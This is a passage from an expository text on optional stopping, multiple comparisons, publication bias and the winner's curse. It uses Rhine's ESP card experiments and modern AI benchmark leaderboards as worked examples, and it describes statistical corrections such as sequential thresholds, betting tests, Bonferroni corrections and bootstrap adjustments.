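| 1 | 19 | 7.0 | 4 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 8.8 | 4 | −0.7 |
| 3 | 16 | 10.4 | 7 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 7 | 9.5 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 7 | 8.9 | 7 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 8 | 8.8 | | |
| 7 | 6 | 8.3 | | |
| 8 | 2 | 7.2 | | |

The telepathy series ended after its worst run, when Rhine called a halt "to await a recovery." Stopping after the third run would have given the highest z-score, 10.4. Five more runs lowered it to 7.2, so the stopping point made the result look weaker than it might have. How the testers chose that point also matters little, because chance gives 19 or more hits in a run only about once in 380 million runs.

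The drop in scores after the third run does need explaining. The first three runs total 51 hits, when guessing would give 15, and the last five total 30, when guessing would give 25. For the first three days Turner mailed her calls to Ownbey by mistake, and Ownbey brought them to Rhine, who already had Ownbey's record on his desk. After that each woman sent her record directly to Rhine, and the scores fell. Rhine examined the first letters and saw no sign of alteration. He suggested that waiting days for the results had made the work monotonous. Calculating the effect of stopping can't show whether alteration or monotony explains the drop.

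The card series is much closer to what Feller had in mind. It began with two poor runs, improved to 7, 8 and 7 hits, and then, in Rhine's words, "was interrupted for a time." The total of 30 hits in 125 trials is 1.1 standard deviations above chance, and guessing does at least that well about one time in six. Dropping the first two runs as an adjustment phase would leave 22 hits in 75 trials, which is 2.0 standard deviations above chance. The series is weak evidence whatever the reason for the interruption, and Rhine did not present it as a success.

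Rhine also reported three other failures from this period. Turner and Ownbey tried telepathy again at 300 miles, scored at chance for four runs, and gave up. Cooper averaged 4.4 over seven runs at seven or eight miles, and Zirkle averaged 5.5 over ten runs at 165 miles. Including the card series, the 26 later runs produced about 136 hits, against 130 expected. Rhine wrote that "a score of such failures" could not statistically impair Turner's first series. But pooling that series with twenty failures of four runs each would cut its z-score from 7.2 to 2.2. Even among 88 runs, though, a single score of 19 is far too rare for luck, so in that sense he was right.

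### Rhine's reply of 1937

By 1937 critics were asking whether the Duke investigators might have chosen to stop testing after some high scores and just before some low ones. Rhine answered that they would have had to predict the next scores from the previous ones, which nobody could do if the results were due to chance. He added that a critical colleague had tested the idea by experiment and found no evidence for it.

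A tester can benefit from choosing when to stop without knowing what comes next, because luck tends to average out. Suppose a subject scores 10 on the first run, for a z-score of 2.5. The next run will probably be about average. If it adds the 5 hits expected by chance, the surplus is still 5, but the standard deviation grows from 2 to 2.8 and the z-score drops to 1.8. Stopping after the high score avoids this expected decline.

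Rhine was right that strategic stopping does not produce extra hits. Chance is unpredictable, so no stopping rule can pick out trials that are more likely to succeed or build up a surplus of hits over many series. But a stopping rule does raise the proportion of series that look significant. This may explain the colleague's finding, because if he compared hit rates, he would have found 20% with or without strategic stopping. To detect the effect, he would have had to count how many series crossed the threshold at some point. Rhine does not say which method he used.

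### Fixed lengths and corrected thresholds

The simplest remedy is to choose the number of trials in advance and calculate the p-value once, at the end. In Rhine's day there was little alternative, because statistical theory had dealt almost entirely with samples of fixed size. *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (Robbins, 1952) says this was partly because experimenters tended to consult a statistician only when the experiment was over. During the Second World War, Abraham Wald developed a theory of tests that can end early, for use on munitions, but he could publish it only afterward.

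One solution is to plan the number of looks at the data and require a stronger result at each one than a single look would need. Doctors had a strong reason to adopt this method, since they don't want to keep giving patients the worse of two treatments. In *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, Gluud and Thorlund (2025) credit McPherson with making it accessible to doctors in a two-page note. He showed that a trial with ten looks keeps its overall false-positive rate at 5% if each look uses a threshold of 1.07%. In a card test of ten runs, the subject would then need 67 hits at the last look instead of 63. The test loses little sensitivity, and the tester can stop early if the subject does very well.

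Later designs spread the allowance for error unevenly, with a very strict threshold at first and almost the ordinary one at the end. Others let the tester add looks as long as the total allowance stays within 5%. According to Gluud and Thorlund, US and European drug regulators have endorsed such plans since 1998, provided the researchers set out the rules beforehand.

Ludbrook's own example was a trial of flower preservatives. He put one rose from each matched pair in rainwater and the other in rainwater with added chemicals, noted which dropped a petal first, and plotted the results against boundaries drawn in advance. At the 5% level, the chemicals were significantly better after 11 pairs, having done better in 10 of them. At the 1% level, the trial would have run to 23 pairs and ended without a significant difference, although the chemicals did better in 18.

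### A betting test

All these plans require testers to know something in advance about their looks at the data. A betting test works even if the tester looks after every trial, has no planned end and stops for any reason. Statisticians call such tests anytime-valid.

The stake starts at 1 unit. Each hit multiplies it by 1.5, and each miss multiplies it by 0.875. Someone who is guessing has a 0.2 chance of a hit, so their average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1, which makes the game fair. Reaching 20 units counts as significant at the 5% level because a guesser has at most a 1 in 20 chance of getting there, however long the game lasts. If the chance were greater, a guesser who planned to stop at 20 would expect to finish with more than 20 × 1/20 = 1 unit, and the game would not be fair.

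The multipliers compare a 30% hit rate with the 20% expected from guessing. A hit is 1.5 times as probable at the higher rate (0.3 ÷ 0.2), and a miss is 0.875 times as probable (0.7 ÷ 0.8). A person whose true hit rate was 30% would reach 20 units after about 110 trials on average, or between four and five runs. Different multipliers would suit different abilities, but the tester has to choose them before seeing the scores.

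In the first distance series, the bettor would have had 995 units after one run, 39 million after three and a peak of 245 million after six. The score of 2 in the last run would have brought this down to 23 million. Since the guarantee covers the highest amount reached, the chance of reaching that peak by luck is at most 1 in 245 million, even if Turner and Ownbey could have stopped whenever they liked. A bettor who carried the winnings through the 26 later runs would have finished with about 30 units.

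In the card series, the bettor would have had 0.31 units after the first run, 0.09 after the second and 0.59 at the end. The series finished above chance, but the bettor would have lost money because the series averaged 6 hits per 25, which is slightly closer to the 5 expected from guessing than to the 7.5 expected from a 30% hit rate. The bettor would not have made a profit by stopping at the end of any run.

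The same test puts a limit on how much optional stopping could have contributed to the results in Rhine's book as a whole. With 24,138 correct calls in 85,724 trials, the bettor would have finished with about 10^679 units. This result holds regardless of when or why anyone stopped, but it assumes that each call had a one-in-five chance of success given everything that had happened before. That assumption holds only approximately for a closed deck, and it fails completely if the subject can see the cards.

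### The Bayesian objection

Some statisticians reject any correction for the stopping rule. Suppose a subject gets four hits and four misses in eight calls, ending on a miss. If the tester had planned eight trials, the p-value is 0.056. If the tester had planned to stop at the fourth miss, it is 0.033. The cards and calls are the same, but the result is significant at the 5% level only under the second plan. It seems odd that the strength of the evidence should depend on what the tester privately intended.

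Bayesian statistics avoids this. A Bayesian begins with odds between two hypotheses and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the data are under one than the other. For the eight calls, the likelihood ratio of a 30% hit rate to a 20% one is 1.5⁴ × 0.875⁴, or about 3. The tester's plan affects the probability of the data equally under both hypotheses, so it cancels out of the ratio. The statistician Francis Anscombe pointed out in 1954 that such conclusions don't depend on the stopping rule.

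Critics usually reply that a determined tester could exploit this indifference. Armitage (2013), in *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting*, explains that the standard formulas for error rates no longer apply when someone analyzes the data continuously. Readers who see many published results have good reason to care about error rates. A Bayesian analysis can be open to the same abuse, depending on its starting assumptions. Suppose the analyst starts by treating every hit rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible and reports a 95% interval for the subject's true rate. The interval closely follows the z-score, so a tester who waits long enough can always stop when it excludes 20%, even if the subject is guessing.

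Comparing chance with a specific alternative protects an analyst much better against optional stopping. The likelihood ratio for a 30% hit rate against 20% equals the bettor's holdings in the betting test. If the subject is guessing, the ratio therefore reaches 20 in favor of 30% in at most 1 series in 20, under any stopping rule. For this kind of question, the two schools can use the same number and differ mainly in what they call it.

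Both also depend on the tester reporting every trial. The decision to stop doesn't affect likelihoods, but discarding earlier runs does. The 23 million units from the first distance series would turn odds of a million to one against a 30% hit rate into odds of 23 to 1 in favor. Like a z-score, though, they can't show where the extra hits came from.

### Stopping and rerunning in AI tests

AI developers face the same decision whenever they can add another run. The result of training or testing a model depends partly on a seed, the number that sets the random choices in a run, so careful developers repeat the run with several seeds and average the scores. That average can be inflated if they look at the scores before deciding whether to add more seeds.

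Suppose a new training method makes no difference. A team compares it with the old method on three seeds and stops if the average difference is positive. If not, the team suspects bad luck, adds three more seeds and reports the average of all six. The average of the first three seeds is positive half the time. Adding the extra seeds makes the overall average positive in another eighth of cases, so 62.5% of useless methods look like improvements. The average reported gain is about 0.12 times the standard deviation of the difference on one seed. As in the two-trial card example, the bias disappears if someone adds up the results from every seed in every project.

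The bias is larger when a rerun replaces the first result. This can happen innocently, because people look for a bug after a surprisingly low score but seldom after a high one. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 88% and a team tests it on 500 new questions, so its score has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If the team discards any score below 88% and instead reports a second test on new questions, the average reported score rises by 0.6 points. To avoid this, a team that finds a real bug after a low score should fix it and also rerun the tests that went well.

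Adding questions until one model leads significantly is like adding runs to a card test until the score is significant. If a developer compares its own model with an equally good one and tests the difference at the 5% level after each of ten batches of new questions, one model will lead significantly at some point about 19% of the time. The leader will be the developer's model in about half of those cases.

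A betting test can handle this too. The tester puts the questions in random order and ignores any that both models get right or both get wrong. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that got a remaining question right. A win for model A multiplies the bettor's stake by 1.2, and a win for model B multiplies it by 0.8. In the earlier example, A answered 440 of 500 questions correctly and B answered 432. If A alone was right on 28 questions and B alone on 20, the bettor would have 1.9 units, far short of 20. If the models kept winning questions in the same proportion, the test would need around 2,300 questions to reach 20, and the additional ones would have to be new rather than repeats of the first 500.

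Companies that run A/B tests, which compare two versions of an online service on live users, often watch the results continuously and have no fixed end date. Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff (2024), in *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance*, propose counting a difference only if it is significant at several looks, which allows a less demanding threshold at each. With ten looks and a threshold of 2.5%, equally good versions produce an average of 0.25 significant looks per test, so five or more can happen in at most 0.25 ÷ 5 = 5% of tests. If a single significant look were enough, the threshold would have to be 1.07% to keep the same 5% limit.

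Sometimes the stopping rule is part of the task. A coding agent may run its program, see an error and try again until it succeeds or reaches a limit. With a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt and a limit of two, it solves 36% of the problems. That score fairly measures what the agent achieves in two attempts, and users may care only about that. But it shouldn't be compared with the score of another agent that had one attempt, since that agent could have the same 20% chance on each attempt.

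## Counting how many comparisons were made

A p-value describes one test. If a tester tries several subjects, procedures or ways of scoring and reports only the best result, luck will produce an impressive result more often than the p-value implies, even if the length of every test was fixed in advance. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem.

### How false positives add up

Suppose a tester runs k independent tests on people who are only guessing, and each test has a false-positive rate of α. One test avoids a false positive with probability 1 − α, so all k avoid one with probability (1 − α)^k. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

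1 − (1 − α)^k

At the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 40% for 10 independent tests, 64% for 20 and more than 99% for 100. With Rhine's stricter threshold, which a guesser passes by luck about once in 143 tests, the chance is 13% for 20 tests and 50% for 100. Similarly, a developer who compares an AI model with an equally good rival on 14 independent benchmarks has a 51% chance of finding a difference significant at the 5% level on at least one, and a 30% chance of finding one in the model's favor.

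The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests. It works even when the tests overlap, because the chance that at least one of several things happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. At the 5% level, a single subject needs 9 hits in one run, each of 20 subjects needs 12, and each of 1,000 needs 15. The correction can hide real ability, though. Someone who truly averages 10 hits a run would score 15 or more only about 3% of the time.

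Finding the number of comparisons, k, is usually harder than applying the formula. k includes every comparison the tester would have reported if it had given a good result, but a published account may mention only the one that did.

### A search for talent

Suppose 1,000 people with no special ability each guess one run of 25 cards. About 17 of them will score 10 or more, and the best will probably have 12. The 17 will average about 10.4 hits, roughly twice the 5 expected from guessing. If they guess another run, they will average about 5, and most likely none will reach 10 again.

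This is an extreme case of regression to the mean, the tendency of people picked for an unusual score to score closer to average the next time. Part of an extreme score is usually luck, and people picked for past luck are no more likely than anyone else to be lucky again. Here all of the surplus was luck, so all of it disappears the next time they are tested.

A tester can still search for talent this way, provided the scores used to pick the subjects don't count as evidence. If the 17 each guessed ten new runs, the tester would be making 17 comparisons instead of 1,000, and a subject would need about 69 hits in 250 trials, where guessing averages 50. Someone who truly averages 10 hits a run would have a 58% chance of passing the first screen, and would average 100 hits on the second test.

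### Linzmayer after the group tests

Rhine found Linzmayer through a search of this kind. In the fall of 1930, Rhine and Zener had their college classes guess numbers and letters in sealed envelopes. The 1,600 guesses came out close to chance overall, but Linzmayer was the top scorer in both of the group tests he took. He got three out of five right when there were ten possible answers, which a guesser would match or beat 0.9% of the time, and four out of five when there were five, which a guesser would match or beat 0.7% of the time. If everyone made five guesses per test, there were 320 score sheets, and about two or three would be as good as either of his by luck. The chance of doing that well on both tests is about 1 in 17,000 for any one guesser, and the chance that at least one of 160 students would do it is about 1 in 100.

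If Linzmayer had only been lucky in the classroom, he would have averaged about 5 hits per 25 from then on. He averaged 9.9 in his first 600 regular trials. Those include the 45 trials on 21 May 1931, with 21 hits, that first made him stand out in individual tests, but without them his average is still 9.8. Selection from the classroom can't explain that score.

His later scores were lower. The table gives the averages for his regular trials, worked out from the hit counts in Rhine's book, and for everything he did in each period. (A later chapter of the book lists the last three regular averages as 6.9, 6.8 and 5.8, which the hit counts don't quite support.)

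| Period | Regular trials | Hits per 25 | All trials | Hits per 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 1931 | 600 | 9.9 | 1,500 | 6.7 |
| October 1931 | 945 | 6.5 | 1,639 | 6.0 |
| March 1932 | 960 | 6.7 | 2,585 | 5.5 |
| March 1933 | 3,000 | 5.9 | 3,000 | 5.9 |

Regression to the mean accounts for very little of the drop from 9.9 to 6.5. Over 600 trials, luck typically moves an average by about half a hit per 25, and the drop is more than five standard deviations. Something other than luck changed, whether in Linzmayer or in the tests. Luck doesn't explain the last period either. Chance would give an average of 5, so an average of 5.9 over 3,000 trials means 110 extra hits, or 5.0 standard deviations above chance.

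How steep the decline looks depends on which trials count as regular. After the first 600, Rhine pressed the tired Linzmayer through 900 more to try to lower his score, and Linzmayer averaged 4.6. Rhine had reason to count these separately, since he had changed the purpose of the test before they began. But with all trials included, Linzmayer averaged 6.7 in the spring of 1931, and his average dropped only slightly in the next period.

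Rhine made a more doubtful choice when he estimated the normal level of ESP. He used only Linzmayer's first 600 trials and Stuart's first 500, because their scores declined afterward. He also left out trials done during illness. The resulting averages mostly fell between 8 and 11 per 25, and he suggested that this might be a natural limit for humans. But anyone whose scores vary will have a high average if the analyst keeps only the trials before a decline.

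The less selected subjects scored much lower than the stars. J. G. Pratt, an assistant in the department, tested 15 students over 10,035 trials while looking for new talent. They averaged 5.4 hits per 25 trials, and their total was only 144 hits more than expected by chance. That excess is 3.6 standard deviations, so even this group's score is hard to attribute to luck.

### How many people the Duke group tested

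A Bonferroni correction for the Duke subjects requires knowing how many there were. Rhine, Pratt and colleagues (1940), in *General Relations of ESP to the Individual Subject*, estimated that 206 people took part in the tests described in the 1934 book, most of them only briefly in groups. With 206 comparisons, a subject's z-score must reach 3.5 to be significant at the 5% level. With a million, it must reach 5.3. Linzmayer's career total was 8.9 standard deviations above chance, Stuart's was 13.1 and Pearce's was 38.8, so all three would remain significant after correcting for any plausible number of uncounted subjects.

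Rhine and colleagues also counted how often subjects reached a z-score of 2.5, which happens by luck about once in 150 tries. In one study, 28 of 66 subjects reached it, when probably one or none would have by luck. Across 25 reports published since 1934, about 18% of subjects did.

Rhine and colleagues also described a series with the opposite result. Three experimenters gave 43 psychology students routine tests by appointment, averaging 425 trials each, and nobody reached a z-score of 2.5. The highest was 2.44, and the best of 43 people guessing at random would average about 2.2. All three experimenters had obtained significant results with the same technique in more informal sessions. Rhine and colleagues asked whether informality had helped the subjects or weakened the precautions, which counting comparisons can't settle.

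### Patterns that analysts found afterward

An analyst can also make many comparisons with a single set of data by dividing it in different ways until a pattern appears. Rhine wrote that he had "combed over" some of his records for relationships within the runs. He found scores that declined over a session, scores higher at the two ends of the pack, and subjects who did best on a particular call.

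One of the declines came from a planned test. Harvey Frick, a graduate student, guessed the suits of 100 playing cards a day for nine days to see whether fatigue would lower his scores. His nine-day totals for each successive group of 20 cards were 58, 50, 48, 38 and 36, where 45 would be expected by chance. His overall score was near chance, but the first and last groups differ by 2.7 standard deviations. That comparison is fair because Frick had set out to look for a decline.

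Rhine then noticed a similar decline in a series that Linzmayer had done for another purpose. Linzmayer called 50 cards in sealed envelopes six times over and got 60 hits in 300 trials, exactly the number expected by chance. The hits in the five successive groups of ten envelopes were 19, 13, 15, 9 and 4. An analyst free to compare any two groups has ten pairs to choose from, and at least one pair would be as far apart as 19 and 4 by chance in about 0.6% of such series. That is still unusual, but the calculation treats the 300 calls as independent. Each group had only ten cards, so if Linzmayer tended to repeat his calls, one lucky match could count up to six times.

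The U-shaped curves come from runs in which subjects guessed the cards in an untouched pack from top to bottom. Rhine added up the hits in each fifth of the pack. The last column below gives the probability of differences between fifths at least this large if the subject's true hit rate was the same throughout.

| Subject | Trials | Hits in each fifth of the pack | Probability by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
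| Pearce | 1,025 | 98, 63, 49, 52, 85 | 1 in 20 million |
| Cooper | 1,200 | 63, 41, 48, 59, 76 | 0.002 |
| Linzmayer | 1,000 | 51, 39, 46, 47, 52 | 0.57 |
| Stuart | 1,000 | 40, 39, 36, 38, 49 | 0.53 |
| Ownbey | 3,350 | 210, 226, 248, 230, 211 | 0.16 |

Rhine combined the first four subjects into one U-shaped curve and contrasted it with Ownbey's, which rises in the middle. But only Pearce and Cooper show a clear pattern, and the differences in the other three rows are no larger than chance often produces. Rhine thought the first four paid more attention at the ends of the pack, and that Ownbey might have tried harder in the middle because she expected it to be difficult. Since differences in attention or effort could explain either curve, neither curve can test that explanation.

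Pearce's pattern is far too strong to be luck. In 40 of these runs he got the last card right 33 times, where guessing would give 8. In 60 runs with another procedure he got it right 52 times. This is a useful clue because the last card is at the bottom of the pack, where it is easiest to glimpse.

The best way to check a pattern found after seeing the data is to look for it in new data. Rhine and colleagues reported one that failed this check. Robert Shulman tested patients with several diagnoses at a state hospital in New York. Nine with involutional melancholia, an old term for depression in later life, averaged 4.72 hits per run over 290 runs, 2.4 standard deviations below chance. Four such patients at a New Jersey hospital also scored low, averaging 4.77 over 100 runs. But when Margaret Price then tested patients with this diagnosis in Ohio, they scored above chance.

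Diaconis describes an experiment by S. G. Soal and Frederick Bateman in which a subject's guesses at first showed nothing unusual. Several years later, the experimenters noticed that the subject seemed to be naming the card two places further down the deck. An analyst who checks five positions, from two cards back to two cards ahead, has a 23% chance of finding at least one result significant at the 5% level by chance alone. With ten subjects, the chance rises to 92%. Soal's group then specified the two-card shift in advance, collected new data, and found the effect again. Diaconis considers this an acceptable use of reanalysis, though critics have questioned whether Soal's records are reliable.

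### Counting every outcome that would have impressed

Sometimes nobody says in advance what would count as a success. In May 1972, Diaconis watched a young card performer, whom he calls B.D., at Harvard. Three papers in the *Journal of Parapsychology* had described experiments with B.D. at Rhine's research foundation.

In one demonstration, onlookers shuffled a red-backed deck and a blue-backed deck and named two cards, the ace of spades and the three of hearts. They then turned over cards from the top of both decks, one pair at a time, until one of the named cards appeared, the three of hearts from the red-backed deck. B.D. shouted "Fourteen," and the fourteenth card after that in the blue-backed deck was also the three of hearts.

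The chance of naming the right position is about 1 in 40 on a typical deal. But Diaconis lists several other outcomes that would have impressed the audience. Both threes of hearts or both aces of spades might have turned up together, or the ace in one deck might have appeared with the three in the other. The matching card might have been fifteenth instead of fourteenth. The fourteenth or fifteenth card might have been the ace of spades. Even the three of diamonds would have seemed close. If all of these count as successes, the probability of success is more than 1 in 8.

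B.D. performed for several hours, often with more than one such test in progress. If each test had a one-in-eight chance of success, ten tests would produce at least one success 74% of the time. The audience mostly responded to complete misses with sympathy, so the misses did little to offset the successes.

### How high the best of several scores will be

When a tester reports the highest of N scores, it helps to know how high luck alone would make it. If the scores are independent and roughly follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest averages

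μ + σ × c(N)

where c(N) depends only on the number of scores. To find it, start with the probability that one score falls below a given level. Raising that to the power N gives the probability that all N scores do, and therefore that the highest does. The average of the highest score follows from these probabilities.

If a model's true accuracy is 75%, its score on a 500-question benchmark has a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 500), or 1.9 percentage points.

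| Number of tries (N) | c(N) | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.0 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.9 points |

A developer who tests ten equally good versions and reports the best will report about 78% on average, although every version's true accuracy is 75%. Most of this inflation comes from the first few versions tested. Going from one version to ten adds 3.0 points, and going from ten to a hundred adds only 1.9 more.

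The table assumes that each try uses its own random set of questions. Developers usually test every version on the same 500 questions, so an easy set raises all the scores and doesn't help one version beat another. If the correlation between scores is r, the excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r). With a correlation of 0.75, the best of ten scores would be 1.5 points too high instead of 3.0. When the versions differ in true ability, part of the best score's lead is real. A developer who picks the highest scorer then usually gets a better model, though the score overstates the improvement.

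### Choices that multiply comparisons in AI tests

An AI score depends on many choices besides the model. Developers choose the prompt (the wording of the instructions), the random seed, and the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training). For agents, they also choose a scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools and decides what happens after each step. They also choose a metric for scoring the answers and which parts of the benchmark to feature. Five prompts, three seeds, four checkpoints and two scaffolds make 120 combinations. If all were equally good and their scores were independent, the highest score would be about 5 points too high on the 500-question benchmark. Some developers also test several variants privately, which adds comparisons that readers can't count.

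The most direct recent evidence concerns prompts. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare meanings. For each model and task, the paper compared the published score with the model's scores under a range of prompts. If developers had chosen prompts without regard to the results, about half the published scores would be above the median across prompts, but most models' scores were above it. The paper calls this "prompt hacking" but notes that it can be innocent, since a developer may just publish the prompt that worked best during development. Some developers may also have chosen a better prompt for good reasons, in which case the higher score would hold up on new questions.

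*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains why choosing the best-scoring prompt biases the score, even though the model stays the same. Equally good prompts will get slightly different results on any limited set of texts, so the highest score is partly luck. The guide therefore recommends choosing prompts on one set of labeled texts and measuring accuracy on another.

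The same applies to seeds and checkpoints. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) recommends that developers report results from several runs, because small changes in wording or temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is) can noticeably change a benchmark score. The average over several seeds estimates what a user can expect, but the best seed's score does so only if the user can also find out which seed is best for each new task.

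Scaffolds can change a score by more than the gap between rival models. In February 2026, the leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software problems, listed Claude 4.5 Opus at 79.2% with two scaffolds and 76.8% with a third. The scaffold may not account for all of this 12-problem difference, because the entries also used different effort settings for the model.

Developers can also choose which metric or subset to report. AlpacaEval 2, which asks an AI judge to compare a model's answers with those of a reference model, has both a raw win rate and one adjusted for answer length. LiveBench has separate scores for several categories, including coding, language and following instructions. A developer who can feature any category, or the overall score, has several chances to lead.

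Some software now makes the choices automatically, trying many prompts or programs on a set of examples and keeping the best. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the winner's score on those examples from how well a prompt chosen this way will do on new tasks, which is what a user needs to know.

Zhang and colleagues' method, SIREN, begins after the search has produced a fixed shortlist of prompts. It repeatedly splits a fresh set of questions in two, using one part to weight the shortlisted prompts and the other to measure how well the weighted choice performs, then averages the results over all the splits. In experiments with 11 open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, they found that reporting the winning prompt's score could overstate its performance and could change the conclusion about whether tuning a prompt was better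 than keeping the default.

The method has a drawback for developers who plan to use only the best prompt. With the weighting in the main experiments, a prompt that scores 80% gets only about 5% more weight than one that scores 75%, so the estimate is close to the average of the whole shortlist. Choosing one winner on the first part of the questions and testing it on the second would estimate that prompt's score more directly, though with more noise.

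### The winner's curse on leaderboards

A public leaderboard picks the highest of many scores even if every developer submits only one. The top score therefore tends to overstate the winner's true ability, which is known as the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of this effect on 14 benchmarks. (SOTA stands for "state of the art.")

Their main example is the February 2026 leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries, each a model combined with a scaffold. If all 173 had been equally good and their scores independent, the best would have been nearly 5 points too high. The true figure must be smaller, because many entries were clearly worse than the leaders and good models tend to solve the same problems. Xu and colleagues estimated it with a bootstrap, a method that draws random samples from the existing data to imitate what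 would happen with new data:

1. Make a table with a row for each of the 500 problems and a column for each of the 173 entries, showing which entries solved which problems.
2. Draw 268 rows at random, allowing repeats. Keep each row whole, so that all the entries face the same problems.
3. Rank the entries by their scores on this sample.
4. Take the entry that came first and subtract its score on all 500 problems from its score on the sample. The difference is the luck that helped it win.
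5. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
6. Multiply the average by √(268 ÷ 500), or 0.73, because scores on 268 problems vary more than scores on 500.

Each sample has 268 problems instead of the full 500 because the leaderboard gap between two nearly tied entries may be luck, and using 500 would treat too much of that gap as real. The smaller samples are noisier, so a small gap matters less.

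The procedure gives an inflation of 1.12 points for first place. Two entries tied at the top with 79.2%, so Xu and colleagues averaged the estimates for first and second place and subtracted 0.90 points from both scores, leaving 78.3%. The order of the top entries was also uncertain. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the random samples, and the third-ranked entry came first in 26.4%. By their default rule, the benchmark could not clearly separate the 13 entries in the leading group.

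During 2025, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times. The median rise was 0.8 points, or four problems, and seven of the 13 were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. The comparison is rough because the inflation estimate comes from the 2026 leaderboard, and because each earlier record presumably included some luck too, which would partly cancel out in the difference. A better way to judge one of these rises is to look at the problems that either the old or new leader solved but the other didn't.

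The inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points across the 14 benchmarks and was more than 1 point on seven of them. The leading group had more than one model on 12 of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Problems | Entries | Top score | Adjusted score | Entries in leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
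| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 9 |
| Tau2-Bench Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |
| Tau2-Bench Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |

The two largest corrections are for benchmarks with only 50 problems. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many problems, because the effect of luck on a score shrinks with the square root of the number of problems. Inflation is also smaller when the lead is large. Tau2-Bench Telecom has only 114 problems, but the top model was far enough ahead that luck had little to do with it placing first.

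Xu and colleagues checked the correction by splitting each benchmark in half at random, 200 times. They used one half to pick the leader and estimate its inflation, and the other half to rescore it. Across the 14 benchmarks, the leader's scores on the two halves differed by 2.38 points on average. The correction reduced this difference to 0.73 points overall, and from 1.96 to 0.18 on SWE-bench Verified. The differences are larger than they would be on the full leaderboard because each half has fewer problems. Scaling 1.96 to the full 500 problems gives about 1.4 points, so the published correction of 0.9 may be somewhat low.

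The correction works better on average than in individual cases. On the LiveBench instruction-following test, it left 3.2 points of a 7.8-point error, and on Tau2-Bench Airline it subtracted too much. In simulations where Xu and colleagues knew the true abilities, it cut the winner's average inflation from 1.41 points to 0.21. But the typical error in a single winner's score fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55, because no correction can measure how lucky a particular winner was.

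The size of the leading group also depends on assumptions. The 500 problems come from only 12 software projects, and a model that suits one project may do well on all of that project's problems. When Xu and colleagues allowed for this, the inflation for first place barely changed, at 1.16 points, but the leading group shrank from 13 entries to 4. When they didn't allow for shared projects but raised the confidence level for each entry's range of ranks from 80% to 95%, the group grew from 13 entries to 24.

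These estimates account only for chance in which problems the benchmark includes. They don't include the variation from rerunning the same model, or the choices developers made before submitting. If a team tries ten scaffolds on the 500 problems and submits only the best, the table has one column for that team instead of ten, and the bootstrap can't correct for the other nine.

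## Allowing for results that were never reported

When a team tests ten scaffolds and submits only the best, the other nine scores go into what researchers call the file drawer, meaning results that were never reported. Readers can't correct for results they haven't seen, but they can calculate how many there would have to be for luck to explain a reported score, and then judge whether anyone could have hidden that many.

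Feller's 1940 criticism of unreported results, in Utts's summary, was that combining only published studies is sure to produce a bias toward successful ones.

Walter Franklin Prince, research officer of the Boston Society for Psychic Research, unintentionally illustrated how selective reporting can inflate scores in his introduction to Rhine's book. He had tested himself for clairvoyance, found none, and reported his scores to show readers what guessing looks like. He made 990 hits in 5,000 trials, ten fewer than expected, but scored 35 in each of two blocks of 100. Had he published only those two blocks, readers would have seen 70 hits in 200 trials, about 5 standard deviations above chance. Prince also left out the scores from what he called "a number of non-significant experiments with another person."

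### Rosenthal's fail-safe number

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal gave the problem its name in *The "File Drawer Problem" and Tolerance for Null Results* (1979), and proposed a way to measure it. His method starts by combining the published studies. If there are k of them, their combined z-score is the sum of their z-scores divided by √k. Now suppose the drawer holds X more studies whose z-scores average zero. They add nothing to the sum, but the divisor grows to √(k + X), so the combined z-score falls. It reaches 1.645, the one-sided 5% threshold, when

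X = (sum of z-scores)² ÷ 2.706 − k

where 2.706 is 1.645 squared. This X is the fail-safe number.

A single study with a z-score of 1.5 is not significant. If ten studies average 1.5, their z-scores sum to 15 and the combined z-score is 15 ÷ √10, or 4.7. Luck alone would produce a score that high about once in a million times. The fail-safe number is 225 ÷ 2.706 − 10, or about 73. Rosenthal suggested treating a result as safe if this number exceeded 5k + 10, which is 60 here, so these studies would pass.

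### Why the hidden results would be low

Rosenthal's formula assumes that the hidden studies average zero, as if researchers had chosen which ones to hide without looking at the results. Jeffrey Scargle, an astrophysicist at NASA, objected to this in *Publication Bias* (2000). If only chance is at work and researchers publish their high scores and hide the rest, the hidden scores must average less than zero. They therefore pull the total down much faster than the formula assumes.

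Suppose that every study tests pure guessing and that researchers publish only the best sixth, those with a z-score above about 0.97. The published studies will have an average z-score of 1.5. To publish ten, researchers would need to run about 60 and hide the other 50, which would average −0.3. Those 50 would cancel the published surplus, whereas Rosenthal's 73 would only reduce it to the edge of significance.

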